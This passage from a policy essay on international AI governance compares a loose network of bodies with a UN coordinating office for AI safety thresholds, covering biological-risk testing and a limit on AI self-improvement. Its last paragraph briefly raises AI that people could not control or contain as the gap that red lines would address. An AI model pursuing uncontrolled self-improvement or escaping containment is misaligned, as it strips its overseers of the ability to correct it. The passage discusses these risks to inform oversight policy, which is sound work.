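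Klein and Patrick still prefer a loose set of bodies, because governments can work on several problems at once, choose members to suit each, and make progress without a treaty. Such a system can also keep working when one body fails. When Britain's testers lost early access to new American models, American testers still had it. But a second body helps only if it can do the same job. Several bodies could test for the biological threshold, but discussion forums cannot replace a missing inspectorate for the limit on self-improvement.

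One remedy is for the UN to coordinate existing bodies instead of making new rules. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, one participant compared this role to conducting an orchestra. Around late 2023, Nabil similarly proposed that UN agencies deal with AI in their own fields and offer voluntary frameworks and advice to governments that lack experts. A small UN office could keep a public register of which body is defining which term, arrange for meetings not to clash, and pay for small delegations to attend. It could also publish a comparison of the competing biological tests. The United States might tolerate this because it creates no authority over American companies.

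Coordination suits the biological threshold, where most of the necessary arrangements already exist and the main danger is that they will not work together. It would do little for the limit on self-improvement, because no existing body has a rule on this to coordinate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* identifies red lines as what is missing, particularly for AI that people could not control or contain. A UN office confined to coordination could not write those red lines.
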